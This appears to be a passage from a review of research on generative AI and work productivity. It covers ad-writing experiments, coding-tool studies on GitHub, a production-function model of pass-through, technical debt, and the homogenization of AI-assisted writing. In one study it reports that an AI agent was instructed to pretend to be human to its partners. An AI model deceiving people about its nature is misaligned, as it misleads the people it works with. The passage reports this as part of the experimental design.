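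Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much the agent adds to what one person could do. In a human pair, both people had to confirm each ad before it counted. A person working alone would not have had to wait for approval and might also have produced more than 3.85 ads.

### Ratings and results on X

About 1,200 other people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Ads made with an agent scored 0.33 points higher for text and 0.13 points lower for images. Raters said they were about equally likely to click on either kind of ad.

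Ads made with an agent may have scored better on text partly because ads by human pairs were more often missing some. Raters judged whether the text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging," and people with an agent were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each of the three text fields. An empty field would lower a human pair's score even if the rest of its writing was just as good.

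Submitting more ads was associated with slightly lower quality. For each additional ad, ratings were about 0.03 points lower for text and 0.01 points lower for images. At that rate, the two extra ads that people made with an agent would lower their text rating by about 0.05 points, much less than their advantage of 0.33 points.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, taking one or two from each team. X showed them 4.9 million times, and people clicked 7,546 times (0.15%). The two kinds of ads did not differ significantly in how often people clicked, what each click cost, or how long people read the report.

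A one-point higher text rating was associated with a click-through rate 0.007 percentage points higher, and a one-point higher image rating reduced the cost per click by 29 cents. Ju and Aral conclude that the effects of the better text and the worse images offset each other.

Both effects were also very small. The agent's advantage in text would bring about 1.5% more clicks, and its disadvantage in images would add about 4 cents, or 0.3%, to the cost of a click. The uncertainty in the click rate is about plus or minus 5%, so the experiment could not have detected differences of this size. The analysis also adjusted the click rate and cost for the ratings, so it compared ads that people had rated equally. "Similar performance" is therefore a fair summary, but the evidence that text and images exactly balance is weak.

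If an ad made with an agent performs as well as any other and takes a third less work, the agent adds value as long as the think tank can use more ads. An advertiser who tests dozens of versions and keeps the best one can use more. But the ads made with an agent had more similar wording, so thirty of them offer less choice than thirty ads by human pairs. The test on X could not measure this loss because it compared single ads rather than each team's whole output.

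### How people delegated to the agent

Ju and Aral recorded every message and edit. People working with an agent sent 62% more messages than people working with a human partner, and a larger share of their messages was about the task. They also made 62% fewer edits to the text themselves. In a typical request, a participant asked the agent to generate an image of a professional-looking person at a desk. Human pairs apologized for fetching coffee and debated whether blue or green would look better.

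People paired with an agent left 58% of the writing to it. In a human pair, the average share left to the partner is 50% by definition. A person who hands most of the work to a human partner may seem unfair and may have to return the favor, but neither concern applies to software. The agent had instructions to pretend to be human, yet 94.5% of its partners thought it at least possible that they were working with AI. These people delegated more than the few who believed their partner was human.

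The amount of delegation could explain part of the results for text quality and variety, but not the results for images. Among people with an agent, leaving all the writing to it rather than none was associated with a text rating 0.30 points higher, less varied wording, and no clear change in the images. If delegation caused the better text, leaving 58% of the writing to the agent would add about 0.17 points, roughly half of the 0.33-point advantage. By a similar calculation, delegation would account for about half of the loss of variety.

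People who delegated more submitted fewer ads, so delegation does not explain the higher volume. Ju and Aral suggest heavy delegators may have been less engaged. The extra ads may instead come from not having to agree with a second person.

In human pairs, people who spent more of their messages on social and emotional matters produced more ads, perhaps because friendly conversation helps two strangers coordinate. When people worked with an AI agent, this benefit disappeared, and such messages were associated with lower ratings.

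All of this evidence about delegation is correlational. Ju and Aral randomly assigned the partner, but people decided how much to delegate. Someone who is used to AI may recognize the agent sooner, delegate more and write better instructions, without any one of these causing the others. The measure of delegation is also imperfect, because it counts any sudden insertion of more than ten characters as the agent's work, including text that a person pasted from elsewhere.

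### Better models, similar grades

Every experiment described so far used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. The effects are probably a different size with newer models, and the weakness in choosing images may have disappeared. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested the effect of better models by giving more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 models of different ages and sizes.

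The tasks included revising a financial report, interpreting a statistical test and making slides, and took about 26 minutes on average. Graders with more than five years of experience in the same field scored the results from 0 to 7. A score of 5 or higher doubled the $15 payment.

Each task had a fixed output, so volume could not change. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%. Average quality rose from 3.32 to 3.91 when people had any AI. On tasks that needed only analysis and writing, without other software, it rose from 3.52 to 4.34.

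Merali also had the models do these analysis and writing tasks alone, and the graders scored their answers. A model trained with ten times as much computing power scored about half a point higher, and the best models scored above 6. But people who used the models scored about 4.35, whichever model they had.

| Model | Grade of the model alone | Grade of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
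| Strongest models | 5 to 6 | about 4.3 |

People improved the work of weak models and made the work of strong models worse. This result is somewhat uncertain because the study split 500 people among 13 models, leaving few for each, and the analysis used only some of the tasks. The study could have missed a modest improvement with strong models.

### Do people just paste the answer?

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues use the term *passive pasting* for submitting AI output with little or no change. This practice explains Noy and Zhang's results well. A third of the people with ChatGPT said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Those who edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting, and longer editing did not bring higher grades. ChatGPT's raw answers scored as well as those of the people who used it.

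Pasting ChatGPT's output would also explain why the gap between strong and weak writers shrank. If everyone submits ChatGPT's work, their own skill has little effect on their grades. The correlation between a person's grades on the first and second tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it.

At Procter & Gamble, many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences in their proposals, but others kept none. The first group may still have done a lot of work, since a person can spend an hour questioning and redirecting an assistant before copying its final answer.

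Merali's results don't fit passive pasting. If everyone had pasted, people with the strongest models would have scored 5 or 6, and people with weak models would have scored no better than the models did. The results don't fit a mixture of people who paste and people who ignore the AI either. If a third of people pasted answers that scored 6 and the rest scored 3.52 by themselves, the average would be the 4.35 that Merali found. But with a model that scores 3.5, the same mixture would average 3.5, and people using such a model actually scored about 4.3.

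Merali's explanation is that people pull the work toward their own standard. They can see how to improve a weak draft, but they make a draft worse when it is better than anything they could write. Merali also suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough to them. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues review an experiment in which radiologists had a related problem. The AI was more accurate than about three quarters of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average, partly because they gave those predictions too little weight.

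People may also have asked worse questions than the researchers did. A model can answer better when it receives the whole assignment than when it receives a hurried summary. Comparing the models' replies with the final submissions would help show whether the questions or people's editing lowered the grades. If excellent replies became mediocre submissions, the editing was at fault, whereas replies that were already mediocre would point to the questions.

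An employer's best response depends on the explanation. If editing makes the drafts worse, people should leave strong drafts alone unless they find a specific mistake. If the problem is the questions people ask the AI, the employer should teach them to give it the full assignment and its background.

### What decides whether quality rises

AI does not always help the weakest workers most. The weakest gained the most in Noy and Zhang's experiment, where ChatGPT's answer was usually better than theirs and they could submit it unchanged. When the AI is often wrong, weak workers can lose the most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and Moon in which ChatGPT lowered the math scores of Korean university students, especially the weaker ones, who had trouble spotting its mistakes. At Procter & Gamble, employees who regularly developed new products gained at least as much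 from AI as those who did not. A person's ability to recognize a bad answer may therefore predict how much they gain from AI better than their general skill does.

Even for similar workers, the result can reverse from one task to another, as it did for the consultants. In Merali's experiment, the task also affected the size of the gain. Grades rose by 0.82 points on analysis and writing but by only 0.27 points on tasks that required other software, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The models in that experiment could only chat, so this comparison is a poor guide to current agents, which can use the software themselves.

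How people use AI on a task also matters. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject and write an essay on it. Access to AI barely changed the quality of these essays. More students used it to explain concepts than to draft text. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay without AI, and the students who had been given access the first time wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. Those who had mainly let AI do the writing lost their gains from the first essay. An employer who assesses only the current report would miss both effects.

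Human and AI judges can rate the same work differently. Ju and Aral also had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rate the ads. It gave similar scores to images made with and without an agent, and rated the ads made with an agent as more likely to be clicked. Human raters scored the agent-assisted images lower and expected no difference in clicks. The test on X also found no difference in clicks, so a manager relying on the model's ratings would have expected too many clicks from the agent-assisted ads.

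Noy and Zhang's human graders agreed only moderately with one another (a correlation of 0.44), which is a good reason to use several graders for each piece. People are also unreliable judges of their own work. At Procter & Gamble, participants with AI were 9 percentage points less likely than those without it to expect their proposal to rank in the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average.

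## Following code from writing to use

The press releases and ads in the experiments above were finished once people submitted them, but code has to be reviewed by other programmers, fitted into a larger program and published before anyone can use it. GitHub, the website where most programmers store their projects, records nearly all of these steps, so researchers can see how much of an early gain in volume remains by the time code is published.

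Suppose a programmer gives a calendar app a button that exports the month as a PDF. The work takes 200 *lines* of code in five *files*. The programmer saves it as three *commits*, each a set of related changes with a short description, then opens a *pull request*, a request for colleagues to review the commits and merge them into the app's main code. The whole app is a *project*, with its own storage area called a repository. Some weeks later the app's maintainers publish version 2.4, a *release* that packages the button with a dozen other changes. Some users install it, and a few of them export a PDF.

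All these counts measure volume, but the later ones are closer to value. Two hundred lines of code may be worth nothing, while a release at least contains work that somebody thought was ready for users. *Pass-through* is the share of a gain at one stage that survives to the next. If AI increases commits by 100% and pull requests by 40%, the pass-through is 40%.

### Field experiments on autocomplete

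The best experimental evidence comes from the middle of this chain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyzes three experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer. The companies designed and ran the experiments, according to MIT Sloan. Each gave a random subset of its developers early access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time only did autocomplete.

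Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. A "task" here is a pull request, according to InfoQ's (2024) report on the study, so the result gives little indication of how many of the extra pull requests became part of something people used.

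### From lines to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured every stage for more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared autocomplete with two kinds of agent. An interactive agent, such as Claude Code on a programmer's own computer, edits files while the programmer watches and approves the changes. An autonomous agent, such as the cloud version of Codex, takes a whole assignment and returns a pull request.

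Developers were not assigned these tools at random, and people tend to try a new tool when they are about to do a lot of coding. Demirer and colleagues accounted for this by matching each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date one year earlier and had been similarly active in the weeks before it. They used the earlier year because many developers in 2025 were using AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year would have included AI users. They compared each developer's weekly output with that developer's average before the adoption date.

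The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. For autonomous agents, the figures include only work the agent itself submitted. These agents can't publish releases, so the releases column has no figure for them.

| | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 187% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
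| Autonomous agents | 658% | 52% | 34% | 72% | 14% | – |

With interactive agents, developers changed more than eight times as many lines but published only a fifth more releases. In the paper's cumulative headline figures, commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when interactive agents are added, and 180% with all three kinds of tool, while releases rise by 30%. These totals add up separate results for different developers, who adopted autocomplete in 2022 and agents in 2025, and no group went through the whole sequence.

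Demirer and colleagues compare their autocomplete estimate, a 36% rise in commits, with the 26% rise that Cui and colleagues found in field experiments. But the 26% figure is for pull requests, which rose by only 11% in the newer study. The 11% is still within the experiments' wide margin of error.

Another check is to apply the same method to tools without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan with no AI features, made 14% more commits in the long run, which the paper treats as no effect. Those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more. Some of the 36% increase for autocomplete may therefore reflect when people adopt tools rather than what the tools do, but timing can't plausibly explain the 109% increase for interactive agents.

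These percentages are also averages over developers, so someone who makes one commit a month counts as much as someone who makes a hundred. Among interactive-agent users, the least active quarter had averaged 0.4 commits a week and increased their commits by 217%, while the most active quarter had averaged about 21 a week and increased theirs by 62%. Weighted by the four quarters' earlier commit rates, the rise in total commits is nearer 70% than 109%.

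### Is the drop-off real?

Agents tend to write wordy code, so part of the 741% gain is padding. Padding can't explain the whole pattern, because gains keep shrinking from commits to releases, and padding does not add releases. The developers weren't splitting their work into smaller commits either, since lines per commit did not fall.

Two problems would make the release figures understate the gain in finished software. The method divides each developer's output by their earlier average, so it excludes anyone who published no release in the weeks before adoption, which is most developers. Someone who published a first app thanks to Claude Code is therefore missing from the release column but included in the others. Counting releases also ignores their size. A team that publishes a new version every month will show no gain even if each version now contains twice as many improvements.

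The pooled 20% also combines tools with different results. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of GitHub's interactive agent or Codex, although the estimates for those two are imprecise. Claude Code may be the better tool, or its early users, who were comfortable working from a command line, may have been better at finishing software.

### From releases to users

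Demirer and colleagues looked at app stores to find out whether people used the extra software. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps appeared each month from 2023 to early 2025, rising to about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in mid-2026, though that increase began before agents were common. On Google Play, a long decline stopped and partly reversed. There was little change on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

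The number of new apps rose, but their total use did not. The researchers added up the ratings (for iPhone apps) or downloads (for Android apps and Chrome extensions) that each month's new releases received in their first three months. These totals were flat or falling in all three stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

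The paper concludes that most of the additional apps are not reaching users, and it rules out the possibility that they serve niche tastes better. The second conclusion seems too strong. If the number of new apps doubles and the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third. Since total ratings were flat, those apps may have drawn users away from other new ones, and some users may have ended up with an app they liked better. An app built for a choir of thirty people can also be worth the afternoon it took to make, even if it never gets ten ratings.

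Even so, a developer releasing apps to the public can't count on twice as many apps bringing twice as many users. The extra apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but competing for the same amount of attention. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use, which users don't have to find in a store.

### The pass-through formula

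The shrinking gains have a simple possible explanation. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to include. If AI multiplies the first ingredient and the second stays the same, the result grows by less than the first ingredient did. Demirer and colleagues express this with a standard production function from economics:

y = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)e^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

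Here *y* is the output of a stage, *x* is what arrives from the previous stage, *e* is the effort people put in at this stage, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The important quantity is σ, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When σ is zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is above 1, enough code can compensate for a lack of review.

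To find the effect of AI, call the sum inside the brackets *S*, and let θ be the part of *S* that comes from upstream, so that θ = αx^ρ/*S*. This θ is also the percentage by which *y* rises when *x* rises by 1%. Now let AI multiply *x* by *A* while *e* stays fixed. The upstream part of the sum changes from θ*S* to θ*S*A^ρ, and the human part remains (1 − θ)*S*. Raising the new sum to the power 1/ρ and dividing by the old output cancels *S* and leaves the factor by which the stage's output grows:

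[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

With σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.5, ρ is −0.75/0.25, or −3. If the number of commits doubles, A^ρ is 1/8, the bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so pull requests would rise by 21%. If the number of commits grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and the result approaches 1.26. A coding tool could therefore raise pull requests by no more than 26%, however many commits it wrote.

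That limit depends heavily on σ, as the next table shows for θ = 0.5.

| σ | Gain at the next stage when upstream output doubles | Gain when upstream output is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 39% | 700% |
| 1 | 41% | no limit |

The value of σ matters little when coding improves modestly, but it almost entirely determines the effect of the enormous increases that agents bring. An estimate of σ from the autocomplete era therefore has to be right to be any use in understanding agents.

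The researchers estimated it from autocomplete because that tool helps only with writing lines, which makes its effect easy to follow through the later stages. The values that fit best were θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. Starting from the measured 228% rise in lines and applying the formula five times gives these predictions:

| | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
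| Predicted gain | 54% | 30% | 19% | 13% | 9% |
| Measured gain | 51% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |

The fit is good, but the researchers chose two numbers to match five and assumed that every stage works the same way. They call the exercise suggestive. Much of the evidence for a low σ is the steep fall at the first step, from 228% more lines to 51% more files. If some of those lines were padding, the real fall was smaller and the true σ is higher. The researchers answer that autocomplete is less prone to this problem because the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion.

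### What would loosen the limit

Under the fitted model, unlimited free lines of code would raise releases by 9.4%. Autocomplete had already nearly reached that limit. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must be doing more than writing lines. They also edit across files, summarize changes and help with pull requests.

A tool's effect on releases depends on which stage of the chain it helps. In the fitted model, doubling the number of lines of code raises releases by 8%, because the gain passes through five stages. Doubling the number of finished pull requests raises releases by 25%, because only two stages remain. Autonomous agents help at this later point, which would explain why their effect on pull requests (72%) is larger than their effect on commits (34%).

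Doing more of the scarce work, reviewing and testing, also helps. Suppose the team in the earlier example doubles its commits and also gets 50% more reviewing and testing done. The human term in the bracket is then multiplied by 1.5^ρ, and pull requests rise by 68% instead of 21%. The additional reviewing could come from people who now spend less time typing, from an AI that reviews code well, or from clearer code that takes less time to review. MIT Sloan reports that Demirer advises companies to look for the steps where people spend too much of their time and see whether AI can help there.

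### Code that slows down later work

The formula treats each month as separate, but programmers have to keep working with the code they merged last month. If that code is hard to understand, every later change takes longer. Programmers call this *technical debt*.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Cursor lets a team store instructions for the AI in a file, and the researchers dated each project's adoption by when that file first appeared, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They chose 1,380 similar projects that never added the file, matching on programming language and on how the projects' activity had changed over the previous months. They then compared the two groups using difference-in-differences.

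In the first month, the Cursor projects added 281% more lines than they otherwise would have. In the second month they added 48% more, and after that the researchers detected no gain. Commits followed the same pattern.

The effects on quality lasted. The researchers ran every project through SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults in reliability, security and ease of maintenance. Warnings rose by 30% and the complexity score, which is meant to measure how hard code is for a person to follow, by 42%. A function with five conditions nested inside one another scores worse than one that handles the same cases in a flat list.

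He and colleagues found that most of the increase in warnings came from there being more code. Once they accounted for the size of each project, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. So the AI-assisted code doesn't seem to have been especially faulty for its length, though there was more of it and it was somewhat harder to read.

A further analysis found that projects with more warnings or more complex code added fewer lines the following month. By the model's coefficients, a 42% rise in complexity would cut the next month's new lines by about 22%, and a 30% rise in warnings would cut them by about 14%. (The paper reports that doubling complexity cuts new lines by 64.5%, but its coefficient implies 39%.) Adding fewer lines isn't always a loss, since a good programmer may spend a month making code shorter.

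These effects are too small to explain why the gain disappeared. Complexity would have had to more than quadruple to cancel the boost from Cursor. The researchers suspect that many developers tried the tool enthusiastically, ran into its limits and stopped using it. Projects did produce more code in months when their teams were still updating their Cursor instructions.

The gains in the larger GitHub study, by contrast, lasted at least 30 weeks. That study followed individual developers, who can spread extra work over several projects, and most of them adopted later and better agents. Some of the comparison projects in the Cursor study were probably also using AI, which would shrink any difference. For teams using current tools, the Cursor study's finding that problems grow with the amount of code is more likely to hold than the loss of speed after two months, because it does not depend on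 how good the AI was in 2024.

### The burden on experienced maintainers

Reviewing code takes time from people who know a project well, and there are usually few of them. In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) at Tilburg University studied what happened to these people when Copilot first appeared. The preview version, released in June 2021, officially supported only five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers therefore compared 1,660 Microsoft-owned open-source projects in those languages with 1,095 in others, such as Java and C++, for a year before and a year after the release.

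Projects in the supported languages gained 18% more new lines and 4% more pull requests. For the same number of pull requests, contributors also had to add 2.4% more commits after first submitting their code, usually because a reviewer had asked for changes.

The averages don't show how work shifted between contributors. Among the least active quarter, commits rose by 44% and pull requests by 18%. The most active quarter, whom Xu and colleagues call core contributors, reviewed 6.5% more pull requests and made 19% fewer commits of their own. They conclude that newcomers using AI submitted more code, and that the extra reviewing kept experienced contributors from writing as much of their own.

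The increase in reviews looks too small to explain the whole drop in commits. Core contributors had been doing about 166 reviews and 976 commits a year. A 6.5% increase is around ten more reviews a year, while commits fell by more than 160. Reviewing alone could account for the loss only if each additional review displaced about sixteen commits. Perhaps the reviews became much longer, or core contributors were also answering questions and repairing merged code. They may also have been moving to other work for reasons unrelated to Copilot. The researchers could see which programming language contributors worked in, but not who was using Copilot.

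Still, the study suggests that a project's total commits can rise, making it appear to do better, while the people who understand it best contribute less new code.

### Do newer agents write code that is easier to maintain?

Copilot in 2021 and Cursor in 2024 were primitive by current standards, and better models have since increased the volume of code. Demirer and colleagues found that among people who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the tool's effect on commits held steady for months, then rose sharply in November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Because these people had already been using the tool for months, the jump probably came from the new model rather than from practice.

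The evidence on maintenance is thinner. In *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a blog post updated in October 2026, Dubach reports that DORA, Google's research program on software teams, found that AI use correlates with both more frequent delivery and less stable software. Teams that deliver more often have more chances to break something, but the finding suggests that the trade-off between volume and quality persisted after AI tools moved beyond autocomplete.

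Agents would loosen the limit if they wrote simpler code, because each review would be shorter. They could loosen it much further by doing the reviewing, provided they caught the mistakes that a human reviewer would. Lijo's experiment with financial briefs is a reason for caution, because the AI reviewer hardly looked for errors after being told they were rare.

A team can measure how its own agent performs by counting the commits that contributors add to a pull request after the first review, as the Tilburg researchers did, and by timing the reviews. If a new agent doubles the number of pull requests and each one takes as much rework and review time as before, the team needs twice as many reviewing hours. If rework and review time per request fall by half, the team can merge twice as many requests with the reviewers it has.

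### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

In the July 2026 note for METR, Kwa infers from the eightfold increase in merged code at Anthropic that researchers' output more than doubled. This is the strongest case that more code can mean much more value. Much of the increase was recent, with code per person rising from 2.5 times the 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times that level in the first quarter of 2026.

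The simplest version of the argument assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. If coding and other work combine with an elasticity of 1, the uplift in value is 8 to the power of one half, or 2.83. Kwa then tried elasticities from 0.5 to 2, and the uplift stayed between 2.75 and 2.91.

That differs from the 26% limit, which came from the same kind of production function, because the two calculations make different assumptions about what people do with the time they save. The pass-through formula holds human effort fixed at each later stage, while Kwa assumes researchers can move their hours to wherever they are most useful. If code becomes free and unlimited, with σ = 0.25 as before, a researcher who used to spend half the week coding can spend the whole week on everything else, which doubles the human effort there. Output then rises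 by a factor of 2 × 1.26, or 2.52, instead of 1.26.

Which model fits better depends on whether the person who saves time writing code can also do the work that is causing the delay. A researcher at Anthropic who saves an afternoon of coding can spend it designing experiments, but a newcomer to an open-source project can't spend it approving pull requests, because only trusted core contributors can do that.

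Kwa's conclusion also requires the new code to be as good, line for line, as the old. He gives several reasons to doubt it:

- AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking a middle value of 1.83 shrinks the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift in value to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa thinks wordiness is a minor part of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when the figure stood at 2.5.
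- Much of the new code may come from barely useful Cadillac tasks, such as the diagrams that METR's own staff now make of every dependency between a project's tasks.
- People may write more code than is good for their research because doing it with AI is fun.

The uplift is 2.33 to 2.66 in a version of the model where AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely.

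Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold than eightfold. The simple formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush is also more concerned than Kwa that the average covers everyone who contributed code in the past year, not just researchers.

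Anthropic's own statement from April 2026 sounds more modest. The company said AI was well short of doubling its overall pace of progress and helped mostly with engineering rather than with judging what research to do. Both claims can be true because AI progress also depends on computing power, which faster researchers do not create. By one rough formula that Kwa cites, making researchers 2.83 times as productive would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.77.

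Records of how Anthropic's researchers spend their time would help settle the argument. Kwa calculates that an eightfold rise in useful code with σ = 0.3 would require AI to make coding 114 times as fast, leaving researchers coding for only 3.5% of their week. He finds that implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5 at Anthropic, twice the value that fits the GitHub data. But if Rush is right that useful code rose only 2.5-fold, the same equations hold with σ = 0.25 and a sixfold speedup in coding, and the uplift in value is just under 1.9.

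## Checking whether many people's work is growing alike

Collective diversity can fall even while the average piece improves. Suppose writers choose among ten equally popular plots for a short story, so two writers have a 10% chance of choosing the same one. Then half of the writers start using the one an AI assistant suggests most often, while the others choose as before. That plot now accounts for 55% of the stories and each of the other nine for 5%, so the chance that two stories share a plot rises to 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or 32.5%.

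Readers might still be happier. If they rate the favorite plot 7 out of 10 and the plots people choose for themselves 6 on average, the average rating rises from 6 to 6.5. But an editor who picks ten stories at random for a magazine gets about 4.6 different plots instead of 6.5.

The loss starts slowly. If a share *a* of writers takes the assistant's favorite, the chance of a match is 0.1 + 0.9*a*², because the assistant adds matches only between two writers who both used it. The first tenth of writers to adopt it raise the chance by less than one percentage point, while the last tenth raise it by 17. A company that looks for sameness during a small pilot may therefore find none.

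### Ways to measure similarity

Real stories aren't labeled by plot, so researchers need a way to compare texts. The usual method starts with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. *Cosine similarity* treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely two arrows point the same way. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the lengths of both arrows. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. Averaging over all pairs of texts gives one figure for the whole collection. Some researchers instead compare each text with the average of all the others.

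A cosine similarity score means little without a baseline. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) found that random pairs of Reddit comments averaged 0.92 under one embedding model, 0.52 under another and 0.11 under a third. Text length also affects the score, even when the authors and topics stay the same. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to ten words, the first model gave an average similarity of 0.904, compared with 0.968 at 150 words.

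Changes in comment length undermined one of Liu's own findings. An earlier study had concluded that conservatives' comments on Reddit shifted toward sameness after December 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments barely changed. But conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. The shrinking had looked like growing variety, so when it stopped, the comments seemed to shift toward sameness. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between the two groups remained.

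Comparing only texts of similar length largely solves this problem. Another common correction subtracts the average embedding from each text's embedding and rescales the result. This is riskier because it can reverse a real effect, as Liu and Shu show with the best-known experiment on AI and story writing.

A count of distinct ideas is closer to what an editor or client cares about. A person or a language model writes down the main idea of each text and groups the ideas that are the same. The number of groups can mislead if one idea dominates, so researchers often report an *effective number*, meaning how many equally common ideas would give the same variety. The result depends on the formula. In the ten-plot example, with half the writers using the assistant, one divided by the chance of a match gives 3.1, while a formula based on entropy, which weights rare plots more heavily, gives 5.3.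 Counts of ideas also depend on judgment, such as whether "time is a thief" and "time is a pickpocket" are one metaphor or two.

*Lexical* measures compare only wording. One, for example, calculates what share of all the five-word sequences in a collection are unique. This detects stock phrases but not two writers making the same argument in different words. *Structural* measures calculate how widely texts' grades vary on features such as depth of argument, but two essays with identical grades can still argue opposite things.

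The measures can give different results for the same work. Entries to programming competitions became more alike in syntax after ChatGPT's release, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found no comparable narrowing in what the code did.

An office can check this by hand by taking twenty reports on similar questions and counting how many pairs give the same main recommendation. Twenty reports make 190 pairs. If eleven reports give the same recommendation and the other nine each give a different one, 55 pairs match, or 29%. To see whether 29% is unusual, somebody who doesn't know which reports used AI can do the same count for twenty reports from before the office began using the assistant.

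### Stories and essays with early assistants

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly assigned each writer no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning whether the writers had used AI.

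| Compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (fit for the audience and for publication) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The stories could be rated more novel even as they became more alike because the raters judged novelty against their own expectations. Each rater read only six stories, so they could not have noticed a plot recurring across the whole group.

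Cosines of similar texts fall within a narrow band, so an increase of less than one point out of 100 isn't necessarily negligible. The stories people wrote alone spanned only 8.1 points from least to most typical, so the increases are 11% and 9% of that range. But the range depends on two extreme stories, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reader of the whole collection would notice the difference. Offering five ideas instead of one did not clearly restore variety, perhaps because all five came from the same model.

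Writers with low scores on a creativity test, which asks for ten words as unrelated as possible, gained the most. Their novelty ratings rose by up to 10.7%, while the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

Padmakumar and He compared two kinds of model in an earlier experiment, reported in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023). They hired 38 experienced writers, who produced 300 short essays on ten questions, such as what students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. Writers could press a key to see five possible continuations, and they accepted one about 70% of the times they asked. The models wrote about a third of the text.

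Another language model then reduced each essay to about seven key points. The researchers scored the similarity of these summaries from 0 to 1, based on how many words they shared in the same order.

| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were unique | 79.2% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| Share of five-word phrases that were unique | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

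The figures in the middle row depend on how similar two points must be to count as the same, but InstructGPT came last at every threshold Padmakumar and He tried.

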